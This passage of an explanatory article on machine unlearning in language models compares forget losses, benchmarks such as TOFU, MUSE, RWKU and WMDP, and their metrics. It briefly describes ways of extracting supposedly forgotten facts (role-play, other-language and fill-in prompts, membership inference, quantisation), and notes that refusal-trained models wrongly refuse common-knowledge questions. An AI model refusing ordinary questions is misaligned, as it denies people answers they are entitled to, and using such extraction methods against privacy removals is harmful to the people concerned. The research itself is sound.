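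Zhang and colleagues call the usual outcome catastrophic collapse. The model moves steadily away from the original until it outputs gibberish on every subject. After Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it repeated the word "always" when asked which city contains the Acropolis.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' attempt to slow this process. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by leaving out the preferred answer. The loss is

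L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

p₀ is the original model's probability, so r is 1 at the start and falls as the model forgets. The number β (beta) is positive and controls how quickly the pressure eases. The slope of the NPO loss equals the slope of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The table gives values for β = 0.1.

| Ratio r | Gradient ascent loss, change from start | NPO loss | NPO slope as a share of gradient ascent's |
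|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 9.8 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 4.5 | 0.40 |

The NPO loss can't go below zero, but it keeps falling towards zero as the answer's probability falls. Gradient ascent and NPO therefore both push the model towards never giving the answer, but at different speeds. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also show that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

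### Replacing the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. In the form that Wang and colleagues used on the noisy WMDP texts, the forget loss is

L_RMU(θ) = average of ‖h_θ(x) − c · u‖² over the forget set

h_θ(x) is the changed model's activations for the text x at a chosen layer, u is a list of random numbers, and c sets its size. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The retain loss has the same form, but compares the activations on the retain set with the original model's.

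This loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when every text in the forget set produces the same activations, c · u. Later layers would then receive identical input for a question about Marlow's birthplace and a question about her street, so the model would give the same next-word probabilities for both. The loss doesn't specify those probabilities, which depend on how the later layers respond to a random input that didn't occur in ordinary training.

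### Training on a different answer

Developers can also train the model to give some other answer, ỹ, with the ordinary training loss:

L_alt(θ) = −average of log p_θ(ỹ | x) over the forget set

In refusal training, ỹ is a reply such as "I don't know". With one fixed refusal, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives that refusal with probability 1. Models trained this way often also refuse questions they should answer. Zhang and colleagues report that such models tended to claim ignorance even on common-knowledge questions.

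Replacement answers give the model something plausible to output. The best-known early example is Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment of 2023. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Eldan and Russinovich used a language model and carefully designed prompts to generate substitute text, then trained on that text with the ordinary loss. If the replacements for a prompt vary, a model that minimises the loss outputs each one as often as it occurs in the new training set. If Marlow comes from York in a quarter of the replacement texts, that model names York a quarter of the time.

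A developer might instead want the model to have no preference between possible answers. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. For K possible answers, a loss with that result is

L_ent(θ) = −average of (1/K) · [log p_θ(y₁ | x) + … + log p_θ(y_K | x)]

The minimum gives each answer a probability of 1/K. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-option version in a small synthetic experiment, replacing the correct label of each forget-set example with the result of a coin toss. They measured the KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions on the forget set. When the examples formed two groups centred on different points, every method except the coin toss brought the divergence below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. The retrained model presumably did not give the two labels equal probability for those examples, so a model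 trained towards an even split could not match it.

### Where each loss sends the novelist's answers

The original model gives Edda Marlow's birthplace and street a probability of 0.90 each. The table shows what these probabilities would become if training could fully minimise each forget loss on its own. The last row shows the retrained model's values.

| Forget loss | Birthplace | Street |
|---|---|---|
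| Gradient ascent | Towards 0 | Towards 0 |
| NPO | Towards 0 | Towards 0 |
| RMU | Not specified | Not specified |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement answers, all false | 0 | 0 |
| High entropy, 10 candidates | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the retrained model | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent uses only the answer's current probability, and NPO adds only its original probability. These are the same for both facts at the start, so no formula that uses only them can bring one fact to 0.60 and the other to 0.02. The difference between the facts lies in the rest of the training data, which neither loss uses.

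Training towards refusals, replacement answers or high entropy could give the true birthplace a probability of 0.60 only if a developer built that number into the training target. The developer could, for instance, put the true birthplace in 60% of the replacement answers, but would first have to know the probability the retrained model gives it.

The last row of the table corresponds to Ren and colleagues' formal target for language models, which is to match the retrained model's output distribution as closely as possible. None of the usual forget losses contains that distribution.

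### Stopping early and the pull of the retain set

A loss with no minimum still produces a model, because training has to stop somewhere. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the birthplace from 0.90 towards zero, passing through 0.60 on the way. A developer who stopped at 0.60 would have the right probability for that fact, but the choice of when to stop would have determined it, which the loss was supposed to do.

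When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, the model most resembled a retrained one at the sixth step, then the resemblance fell sharply. They found that the best stopping point varied between tasks with no discernible pattern. To compare methods, they plotted each at the epoch (one pass through the forget set) where it came closest to the retrained model. This is a fair way to show what a method can achieve, but a developer without a retrained model can't use it. In their experiments on books and news articles, Li and colleagues chose among ten versions of the model saved during training.

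If training lowers both of Marlow's facts at the same rate, no stopping point gives both the correct probability. Both start at 0.90, so when the birthplace reaches its correct value of 0.60, the street is also at 0.60. By the time the street reaches its correct value of 0.02, the birthplace has fallen to 0.02 as well. NPO doesn't help, because it is almost identical to gradient ascent near the birthplace's correct value. With β = 0.1, NPO's slope at 0.60 is still 98% as steep as gradient ascent's.

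The retain loss can prevent the fall to zero, but then λ decides where the answer ends up. For a simple case, imagine a retain set that includes the question about Marlow's birthplace many times, with the right answer in 60% of the copies. The ordinary training loss on this set alone has its minimum at 0.60. Adding gradient ascent on the right answer gives

J = log p − λ · [0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p)]

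If λ is below about 1.67, J has no minimum and p falls towards zero. Above that, the minimum is at p = (0.6λ − 1)/(λ − 1), which is 0.20 for λ = 2, 0.50 for λ = 5 and 0.56 for λ = 12. The minimum approaches 0.60 only as λ becomes large enough to make the forget loss negligible, so in this example the forget loss only adds error.

Developers can't usually drop the forget loss and rely on the retained text, because their retain set is often a small sample that may not mention Marlow. Training on it then affects the model's answer about her birthplace only indirectly, through weights that her facts share with other subjects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on TOFU the retain loss preserves the style and sentence patterns of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, as a model retrained without the forgotten authors would. This could explain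 why a moderate λ improved forgetting in their experiments, but the explanation depends on TOFU's authors being invented, which leaves the retrained model little basis for a correct guess. Marlow's birthplace appears in several other documents, so a fluent wrong answer would usually be a mistake.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one answer's probability raises others. The forget losses that lower an answer's probability contain no term specifying which others should rise. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that an answer's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because the logits of other tokens rise. For example, the model might give Leeds, Marlow's birthplace, a probability of 0.90, and York and Hull 0.05 each. Lowering the logit for Leeds until its probability is 0.60 leaves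 York and Hull at 0.20 each. Raising only the logit for York can also bring Leeds down to 0.60, but York is then at 0.37 and Hull at 0.03. A loss that depends only on the probability of Leeds has the same value in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues therefore apply their forget loss directly to the logits of unwanted words, and train the model to keep the other words in the same answer. In one version, they hide each word in turn and use a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. Words that it predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. DistilBERT is a crude substitute for a retrained model because, unlike the original model, it did not train on the forget set. However, this method treats each word as either entirely general or entirely unwanted. If DistilBERT predicts Leeds, training reinforces the word, and otherwise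 the loss drives its logit down without limit, so the result is not 0.60 in either case.

Li and colleagues found that when unlearning lowers the probability of an unwanted full-sentence answer, the probability moves to answers that were already likely under the model, which are often paraphrases of the unwanted one. They call this the squeezing effect. It is mathematically plausible because, if the logits could change independently, one step of gradient ascent would raise every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternatives would gain most.

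In one example from TOFU, a model has learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the probability score of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the original wording, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The model's new answer was "She mainly writes in English."

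To find out whether this was typical, Li and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's authors and collected varied answers from the original model. They sorted these into the most probable 20%, the next 40% and the least probable 40%, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable group was the closest. After NPO, the model's answers were only slightly less close than that group, closer than the middle group, and considerably closer than a retrained model's answers. Li and colleagues also tracked each group's probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable answers at first became more probable as the target answer became less probable. This pattern persisted under NPO, but gradient ascent later destroyed it along with the model's abilities.

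The comparison with the retrained model is the strongest part of this evidence. The example about English is weak on its own, because a model that had never been trained on text about Hsiao might well guess English too. The ratings are flawed because the printed instructions to the judge define the top score as both "success" and "identical meaning", which are opposites when the aim is to forget. The ranking of the three groups suggests that the judge took the top score to mean identical meaning. This makes the first experiment's scores interpretable, but it is still unclear what to conclude from Li and colleagues' later claim that their method earned higher similarity scores than its rivals.

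Whether the squeezing effect is a failure depends on the forget target. If a rights holder wants a model to stop reciting a song, a paraphrase may be acceptable, and the loss has worked as designed. If someone wants a private fact removed, a paraphrase reveals as much as the original sentence. If the aim is to match a retrained model, the relevant measure is the fact's total probability across all its wordings. Suppose the original model gives 0.50 to "She comes from Leeds", 0.40 to "Her home town is Leeds" and 0.10 to an answer that names York. Removing the first sentence and sharing its probability in proportion leaves Leeds with 0.80 in total, and the squeezing effect would leave it with more. Judged by the loss on the target sentence, the model would seem to have forgotten almost completely, but the probability of Leeds would still be well above the 0.60 that a retrained model would give.

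Li and colleagues respond by adding the model's own likely answers to what it must forget. One version of their method lowers the probabilities of the target token and the most likely tokens at each position. The other has the model generate whole answers and adds them to the forget set. Both versions make the model produce fewer paraphrases of the forgotten answers, but neither specifies how unlikely an answer must become.

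In Li and colleagues' tests on the Harry Potter books, the original Llama 2 model scored 0.47 for overlap with the correct answers to questions about the books, a retrained model scored 0.30, and both versions of the new method scored zero. Li and colleagues describe this as complete forgetting, but it is more forgetting than retraining produced. The score for knowledge that the model should have kept also fell from 0.69 to 0.39, while the retrained model's stayed at 0.69. On news articles, the second version scored 0.325, close to the retrained model's 0.317, so the method does not always forget too much.

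### Writing the desired answer in advance

Some recent methods specify what the model should output after forgetting. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on deliberately vague replacement answers. Each one must leave out the sensitive details, fit the question and introduce no new sensitive information. For example, when asked how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented person whose email address it has memorised, the model should reply that they can use conventional electronic communication channels.

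A language model writes the replacements, along with four kinds of variation on each question. It rewords the question, places it in a situation, adds noise, or changes its logic, for example by asking for the parts of an email address. A further check looks for privacy risks in every new answer, and an answer that fails goes back for rewriting. The loss then has three parts:

L = (training loss on the new answers and general text) + (training loss on the retain set) + (KL divergence from the original model on the retain set)

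All three have a weight of 1, which sets a trade-off just as any other λ would. On KnowUnDo, a benchmark of sensitive personal questions, a Llama 2 model trained this way forgot 88% of the targeted facts by Xu and colleagues' measure and kept 74% of the others. NPO with a retain loss forgot 99% but kept only 45%, and its answers about the forgotten facts were close to gibberish.

ReLearn has an advantage over a loss that leaves the new answer to chance, because it gives training a definite aim and anyone can read the replacement answers and object to them. But it assumes that a vague answer is the right one. Xu and colleagues also write that an unlearned model should ideally behave identically to a retrained model, which is a different aim. A retrained model would still often name Marlow's birthplace, whereas a model that minimised the loss on vague answers never would. Consistently vague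 answers about one person might also show users that someone had asked for her details to be removed.

Developers can also choose the target for a model's activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, described an early version called CUT that used a chosen direction instead of a random vector. CUT subtracts the activations for "You are an expert at" some subject from those for "You are a novice at" it, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's usual activations on hazardous text to get the target. The paper warns that a badly chosen direction may degrade the model in unintended ways. The difference between the two prompts is meant to represent a lack of knowledge, but it might partly represent the way a novice talks.

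A random vector avoids that assumption, but it is only one of many possible targets. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts the vector's length to the original activations and another that adds random noise to them instead of replacing them. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the target is a direction in the activations that the researchers associate with truth. On two models with 7 billion weights, RMU with this target still unlearned the hazardous material in WMDP and also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The choice of target vector can therefore change a model's truthfulness, even when the request is only to forget hazardous biology.

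## What do benchmark scores show when the target is unclear?

Researchers usually choose between unlearning methods by comparing benchmark scores, and a score, like a loss, needs a target. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) start from the classical target, the retrained model. Because that model is rarely available, they use a substitute: the unlearned model should no longer memorise content from the forget set and should preserve everything else. A method that does very well against this substitute can still do badly against the classical target.

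### When a lower score is a worse result

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks several models where Edda Marlow was born, and scores each answer 1 if it contains the true birthplace and 0 if it doesn't. The original model averages 0.90 and the retrained model 0.60. Method A's model refuses every question about Marlow, so it scores 0. Method B's model gives the true answer 60% of the time, so it averages 0.60, the same as the retrained model.

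| Model | Score | Rank if lower is better | Distance from the retrained model | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, unchanged | 0.90 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |

A ranks first if lower scores are better. If the models are ranked by how close they are to the retrained model, B comes first and A comes last, behind an unmodified model.

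The two rankings differ much less on Marlow's childhood street, which a retrained model would hardly ever name. A low score therefore indicates closeness to the retrained model reasonably well when the forget set was almost the only source of the answers, but poorly when the model could have learned or guessed them from other text.

### TOFU: comparing the model with one that never saw the authors

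In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented the people whom the model must forget, so that the forget set was the only source of information about them. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers fine-tuned existing language models on this text. The task is to forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little compute because pretraining doesn't have to be repeated.

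The main forgetting score starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question q:

R(q) = [average of p(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the wrong answers â] / p(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here |â| is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is a geometric average probability per token, and answers aren't penalised for length. GPT-4 supplies five wrong answers per question, each with the same sentence pattern as the right one. The right answer, ã, is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data. For one author who writes historical fiction, one wrong answer is that her main genre is romance. If the paraphrase has an average probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong answers average 0.30, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no information about the answer should have a ratio near 1.

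Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. If F_U(x) is the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) is the same share for the reference model, the test uses the widest gap between them:

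D = largest value of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)| over all x

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of seeing a gap at least this wide if both sets of ratios came from one distribution. With n questions, the approximation given in the paper works out as

Forget quality ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²), with a maximum of 1

Maini and colleagues treat a high p-value as strong forgetting and one below 0.05 as a detectable difference. A good score means that, on these questions, the test did not distinguish the unlearned model's preference for true answers from that of a model never trained on the authors. It doesn't establish (ε, δ)-unlearning, which would require many training runs to test.

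Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may still achieve high forget quality, because it may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities. They therefore also report model utility, which combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single very low result lowers it sharply. With eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

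None of the four algorithms tested did well on both scores. When the models had to forget two authors, forget quality never reached 0.05. With more authors, some versions reached high forget quality, but only after they had become unusable. One model, asked about an author's future career, ended its answer by repeating the word "running".

TOFU also shows that a model can score well above zero on questions about authors it has never been trained on. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the true answers, before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. The answers tend to repeat the author's name and other words from the question, which probably accounts for much of the initial score.

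Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies use TOFU's questions but drop the reference model, and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. This can reward a model that no longer writes fluently. In *ReLearn*, which counts lower overlap as better forgetting, gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.00 for overlap and had a perfect forgetting rate on 200 of TOFU's questions, but GPT-4o rated the fluency of its answers at 1.03 out of 5. ReLearn's own method scored 0.29 for overlap, with a forgetting rate of 0.81 and a fluency rating of 4.76. Its overlap is much closer to the 0.36 of a model that never saw the fictional authors in TOFU, although that figure comes from an experiment with a different version of Llama and a different sample.

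Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, would not have exposed the problem. It is low when a model can easily predict each successive word, so endless repetition scores well. Xu and colleagues measured 2.84 for the broken model and 17.00 for the original, so the broken model would usually be judged more fluent.

### MUSE: six criteria, one of them relative to retraining

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting on real text. The two tasks are to forget a set of BBC news articles (about 0.8 million tokens) and to forget the Harry Potter books. As in TOFU, the reference model is fine-tuned without the forget set.

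Lee and colleagues list three things that the owner of the data might want. The model should not continue the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that it was trained on the text. The company that runs the model wants three more: the model should keep its other abilities, and the unlearning method should handle both large forget sets and repeated requests. Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should ideally score about the same as the retrained model on any measure. However, they use the retrained model's score in the formula for only one of the six criteria, privacy leakage. For word-for-word continuation and questions about the content, they use ROUGE and treat lower scores as better.

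The table gives some of their results on the news articles, with ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100. The fourth column is the distance between the third column and the retrained model's 33.1. The task vectors method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

| Model | Continuing the articles | Questions about them | Distance from retrained | Questions about other articles |
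|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 30.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 26.9 | 49.0 | 15.9 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 33.1 | 55.8 |

The reversal from the invented example also appears in real data. Gradient ascent gets the best possible score, 0, on questions about the forgotten articles, but the original model's score is closer to that of the retrained model, which never saw the articles and scores 33.1. Task vectors left the model answering slightly more of these questions than before, and its score is exactly as far from the retrained model's as gradient ascent's is. The retrained model's score doesn't necessarily mean that it knows a third of the facts, because guesses and shared wording also produce overlap.

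Matching the retrained model on one average score is also weak evidence. A model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss scores within 2.1 points of the retrained model on the forgotten articles, but it loses half its score on the articles it should remember.

For privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues run a membership inference attack and measure how well it separates forget-set articles from unseen ones by the area under a curve, AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack does no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 mean almost perfect separation, in opposite directions. The score is

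PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

The retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 on the news articles and the original model had one of almost 0, so the original's PrivLeak is about −100%. Negative values mean that the forget set still looks too much like training data. Large positive values mean that it looks even less like training data than text the model was never trained on. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 108%, so an attacker could tell that someone had tried to remove the articles.

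Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2%, just outside the 5% margin that Lee and colleagues allow, although the model could no longer answer anything. A likely explanation is that a model this broken treats all articles much alike. A single score therefore can't rule out a broken model, even if the score is measured against the retrained model.

Lee and colleagues tested the last two criteria by enlarging the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, by making four requests one after another. Performance on the retained articles fell in both cases. These tests support claims about how much performance a model loses as unlearning requests accumulate, but they don't show how close it stays to a model retrained after each request.

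### RWKU: famous people and no reference model

*RWKU* targets everything a model knows about a famous person. Jin and colleagues supply only the person's name and a short description. They have no forget set, retain set or retrained model, because the relevant training text is usually secret and scattered over many documents. They score answers by overlap with the correct ones, and a lower score is better.

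They chose people as targets partly because they think a person gives the request clear boundaries. Yet their own example requires deciding which related facts the model should forget. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The best forgetting score for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights came from in-context unlearning, which leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt to behave as if it had forgotten the person. This cut the average overlap from 79.6 to 12.8, while NPO, the best method that altered the weights, reached 26.2. On the smaller Phi-3 model, the same instruction only reduced the score from 51.8 to 36.0. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions, which is unrelated to the information about the person stored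 in either model. The instruction also harmed Llama 3's answers to questions about related people and things, where overlap fell from 90.7 to 55.7.

A good RWKU score is therefore evidence that a model reveals fewer facts about a person in response to the test's prompts. Those prompts are more varied than in most benchmarks and include nine kinds of attack, such as asking the model to play an expert, asking in another language, or giving facts about the person and asking for the name.

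The variety matters because a method may make a model fail on only one kind of question. After Llama 3 was trained to reply "I do not know the answer", its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. This method would rank among the best on a benchmark made only of ordinary questions and among the worst on one made only of blanks.

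### WMDP: hazardous questions as a proxy

*The WMDP Benchmark* (short for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy") concerns an ability instead of a person or a text. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions, by RWKU's count, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The forget texts are research papers and documents from software projects, and the usual retain set is text from Wikipedia. Lower accuracy on the questions counts as better if accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stays high.

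*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows this scheme. It measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and reports that its method lowers both further than RMU does, with slightly higher MMLU scores. The comparison shows which method suppresses correct answers with less loss of general performance. But as Yoon and colleagues observe, making a model less capable in these fields does not correspond to deleting any defined part of its training data.

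Without a reference model, it is unclear how low the score should go. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing. A model retrained without the hazardous papers would probably do better, since ordinary biology textbooks would help it answer some of the questions. A developer who aims for 25% is therefore trying to remove more knowledge than retraining would. That may be sensible for safety, but it is a separate decision from trying to match a retrained model.

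Scores below 25% are a warning sign even if the benchmark is accepted as a valid measure of forgetting. Random guessing would get about 250 of 1,000 four-option questions right. A model that gets only 50 right must be avoiding the correct options, which requires some way of recognising them.

### Testing the tests

Since each score misses something, some researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves. Maini and colleagues tested forget quality by listing results a sound measure should give, then checking for them in models whose training history they knew. Several checks gave the expected result. Reference models fine-tuned on slightly different shares of the authors were hard to tell apart on the forgotten authors, with values between 0.77 and 0.99, while the original model was easy to tell apart from all of them.

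Two of the checks had worse results. The table shows forget quality for models that had not undergone unlearning, each compared with the reference model for the given number of forgotten authors.

| Model | 20 authors | 10 authors | 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, knows all the authors | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Base model, never saw any of them | 0.0031 | 0.0297 | 0.1650 |
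| Random weights | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

Maini and colleagues expected both the base model and the random model to have high forget quality, and warned that even random models might pass the test. The random model instead scored about as badly as the original, which is reassuring. The base model scored below 0.05 in two of three comparisons, even though it has never encountered the forgotten authors. The test may be detecting that the reference model, unlike the base model, was trained on many other invented authors in the same format. A low forget quality therefore does not prove that a model still knows anything about the authors it was supposed to forget.

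Another problem with the top row is that its p-values come from forget sets of different sizes, so they are not comparable as measures of forgetting. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of evidence for it. Inverting the approximate formula gives gaps of about 0.33, 0.41 and 0.45 for the original model. The gap is widest for two authors, but forget quality is also by far the highest there, because two authors supply only 40 questions and 20 authors supply 400. At the 0.05 level, a gap of 0.10 is enough to fail the test with 400 questions, while a gap of 0.30 still passes with 40.

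The test also does not take into account which ratio belongs to which question. Suppose the reference model clearly favours Marlow's true birthplace, which is widely published, with a truth ratio of 0.2, and has no preference about her street, which is private, with a ratio of 1. An unlearned model with these ratios swapped has lost the birthplace and kept the street, but D is still zero because the two values are the same.

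In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared the loss of the unlearned model with that of the reference model for each question in TOFU's forget set, once on the original answer and once on a paraphrase. The results differed greatly, and forget quality depended strongly on which answer they used. This fits the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from one sentence to its paraphrases. TOFU's score is less likely to miss that shift because it uses a paraphrase, though it uses only one.

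Even the formula for the truth ratio varies between papers. *Replay What Matters* (2026) prints it with a geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, where TOFU uses an arithmetic mean. Suppose the five wrong answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 per token, and the right answer has 0.15. TOFU's formula gives 1.20, which means the model favours the wrong answers, while the geometric version gives 0.92, which means it favours the right one. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also reports an inverted and capped version, in which higher values indicate more confidence in the correct answer. Comparisons within one paper are fair if every model gets the same formula, but truth ratios from different papers may not be comparable.

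*OpenUnlearning* (2025) addresses this fragmentation with a shared collection of benchmarks, methods and metrics. It compares 8 unlearning methods on 10 metrics and releases the resulting models so that others can test new metrics on them. It also calls for meta-evaluation, or tests of how well the metrics work. Checks like those in TOFU are a simple form of this, because the experimenter already knows which models saw the data. Such checks can show whether a metric separates knowledge from ignorance in known cases, but not whether ignorance, closeness to retraining or silence is the right aim for a particular request.

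Thaker and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, argue that the trouble comes from features that many benchmarks share. They attack particular unlearning algorithms to give examples of how a benchmark can show misleading progress, not to discredit the algorithms. They concede that a fully comprehensive benchmark would be extremely hard to build. Yoon and colleagues add that incentives make the problem worse. Once failure to answer becomes the standard score, methods designed to block answers have an advantage, and "better unlearning" comes to mean blocking answers more reliably on the benchmark's prompts.

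### Why membership inference suits only one of the goals

Membership inference may avoid these difficulties when the goal is untraining, since it tests for traces of training instead of particular answers. It does not suit concept removal, on the distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw between the two.

The table gives invented values of the average loss per token for the example of the developer with 500 toxic comments. A lower loss means the text is more familiar to the model.

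| Model | The 500 listed comments | Other toxic comments in the training data | Unseen toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Retrained without the 500 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Retrained without any toxic comments | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A typical attack compares the listed comments with unseen ones of the same kind. In the original model, the difference of 0.6 shows that the 500 were in the training data. Neither retrained model shows a difference, so both pass, although one has kept nearly everything it learned about writing toxic comments. The attack doesn't distinguish the two models because it tests for the extra familiarity that comes from having seen those exact texts.

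The choice of comparison text can also make correct concept removal look like a failure. Suppose unseen comments that are ordinary and polite have a loss of 2.5 in every model. The model retrained without any toxic comments has a loss of 3.5 on the 500, which is 1.0 higher. A score like PrivLeak would count this gap as excessive forgetting if its baseline were the model retrained without the 500, even though 3.5 is the correct loss for concept removal.

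MUSE and RWKU interpret high loss on the text to be forgotten in opposite ways. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues treat an abnormally high loss on the forget set as a leak. In RWKU, Jin and colleagues treat a higher loss on text about the forgotten person as better, and want it to be well above the loss on unrelated text. After one form of gradient ascent, the RWKU loss score rose from 226.7 to 1,640.9 for the forgotten people and from 230.4 to 766.2 for unrelated text.

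Each reading suits a different goal. Someone who wants to hide that a text was in the training data needs the loss to look ordinary, while someone who wants to remove a whole subject should expect it to rise. Without a reference model, we can't tell whether 1,640.9 is high enough or far too high. The loss on unrelated text more than tripled, which suggests that much of the rise came from general damage to the model.

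### Where output scores measure the right thing

Many requests concern only what a model outputs and have nothing to do with retraining. A newspaper may only want a chatbot to stop reciting its articles, and a company may only want its assistant to stop giving out an employee's home address. A test that counts forbidden outputs measures success at these goals directly. Yoon and colleagues object to calling such output blocking unlearning, but they accept that it may be what a developer wants and that output scores are informative about what a model produces under a given set of prompts.

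The ranking in the Marlow example reverses again for this aim. If she wants the assistant not to state her birthplace, method A does what she asked, while method B still states it 60 times in 100. Method B's failure matters to her even though a retrained model would fail just as often. If the only question is what users of the assistant will see, it is also not a defect of RWKU that an instruction alone can rank first. Other tests, such as further training, are needed to check whether the facts remain in the model.

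A score for non-disclosure still needs a standard of success. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues propose three conditions: little enough of the target remains, the model stays useful enough, and nothing else changes too much. Testers must set the limits before they see the results, and the conditions must hold for every route to the information and every kind of attack within the scope of the request. The instruction that came first on RWKU looks less impressive by this standard. Its overlap on Llama 3 was 1.9 for ordinary questions, 10.3 for attacks and 26.2 for fill-in-the-blank sentences, so with a limit of 5 it would pass only on ordinary questions. It might also fail because scores on related subjects fell by 35 points.

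Averages are also a poor measure of whether a model has forgotten private information. An average overlap of 0.01 over 100 facts could mean that the model reveals an occasional word, or that it reveals one fact in full and nothing about the other 99. If that one fact is a home address, the average is of little use to the person who lives there. SUITE counts a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question reveals it, which is closer to what people want when they ask for private information to be removed.

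## Is the information gone, or does the model only fail to state it?

Suppose an unlearned model never outputs the name of the street where Edda Marlow grew up, however a tester words the question. Unlearning may have removed the fact or only suppressed it. Yoon and colleagues list several changes that can bring supposedly forgotten material back, including quantisation, which stores the weights as coarser numbers to save memory. Quantisation adds no facts, so any fact that reappears must have been in the model already.

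Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Their example is a question about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If an algorithm has removed it, the weights should be the same as they would be if the true answer were 1949, apart from the chance variation of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning algorithm, removal is complete if

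I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0, when the weights contain no information about the answer, to 1 bit, when they fully determine it.

The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also stricter than the retraining definition, under which the weights may still contain information about Marlow's birthplace from other documents. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, because that would require training many models on data from worlds with different answers. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence.

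### Why relearning needs a comparison

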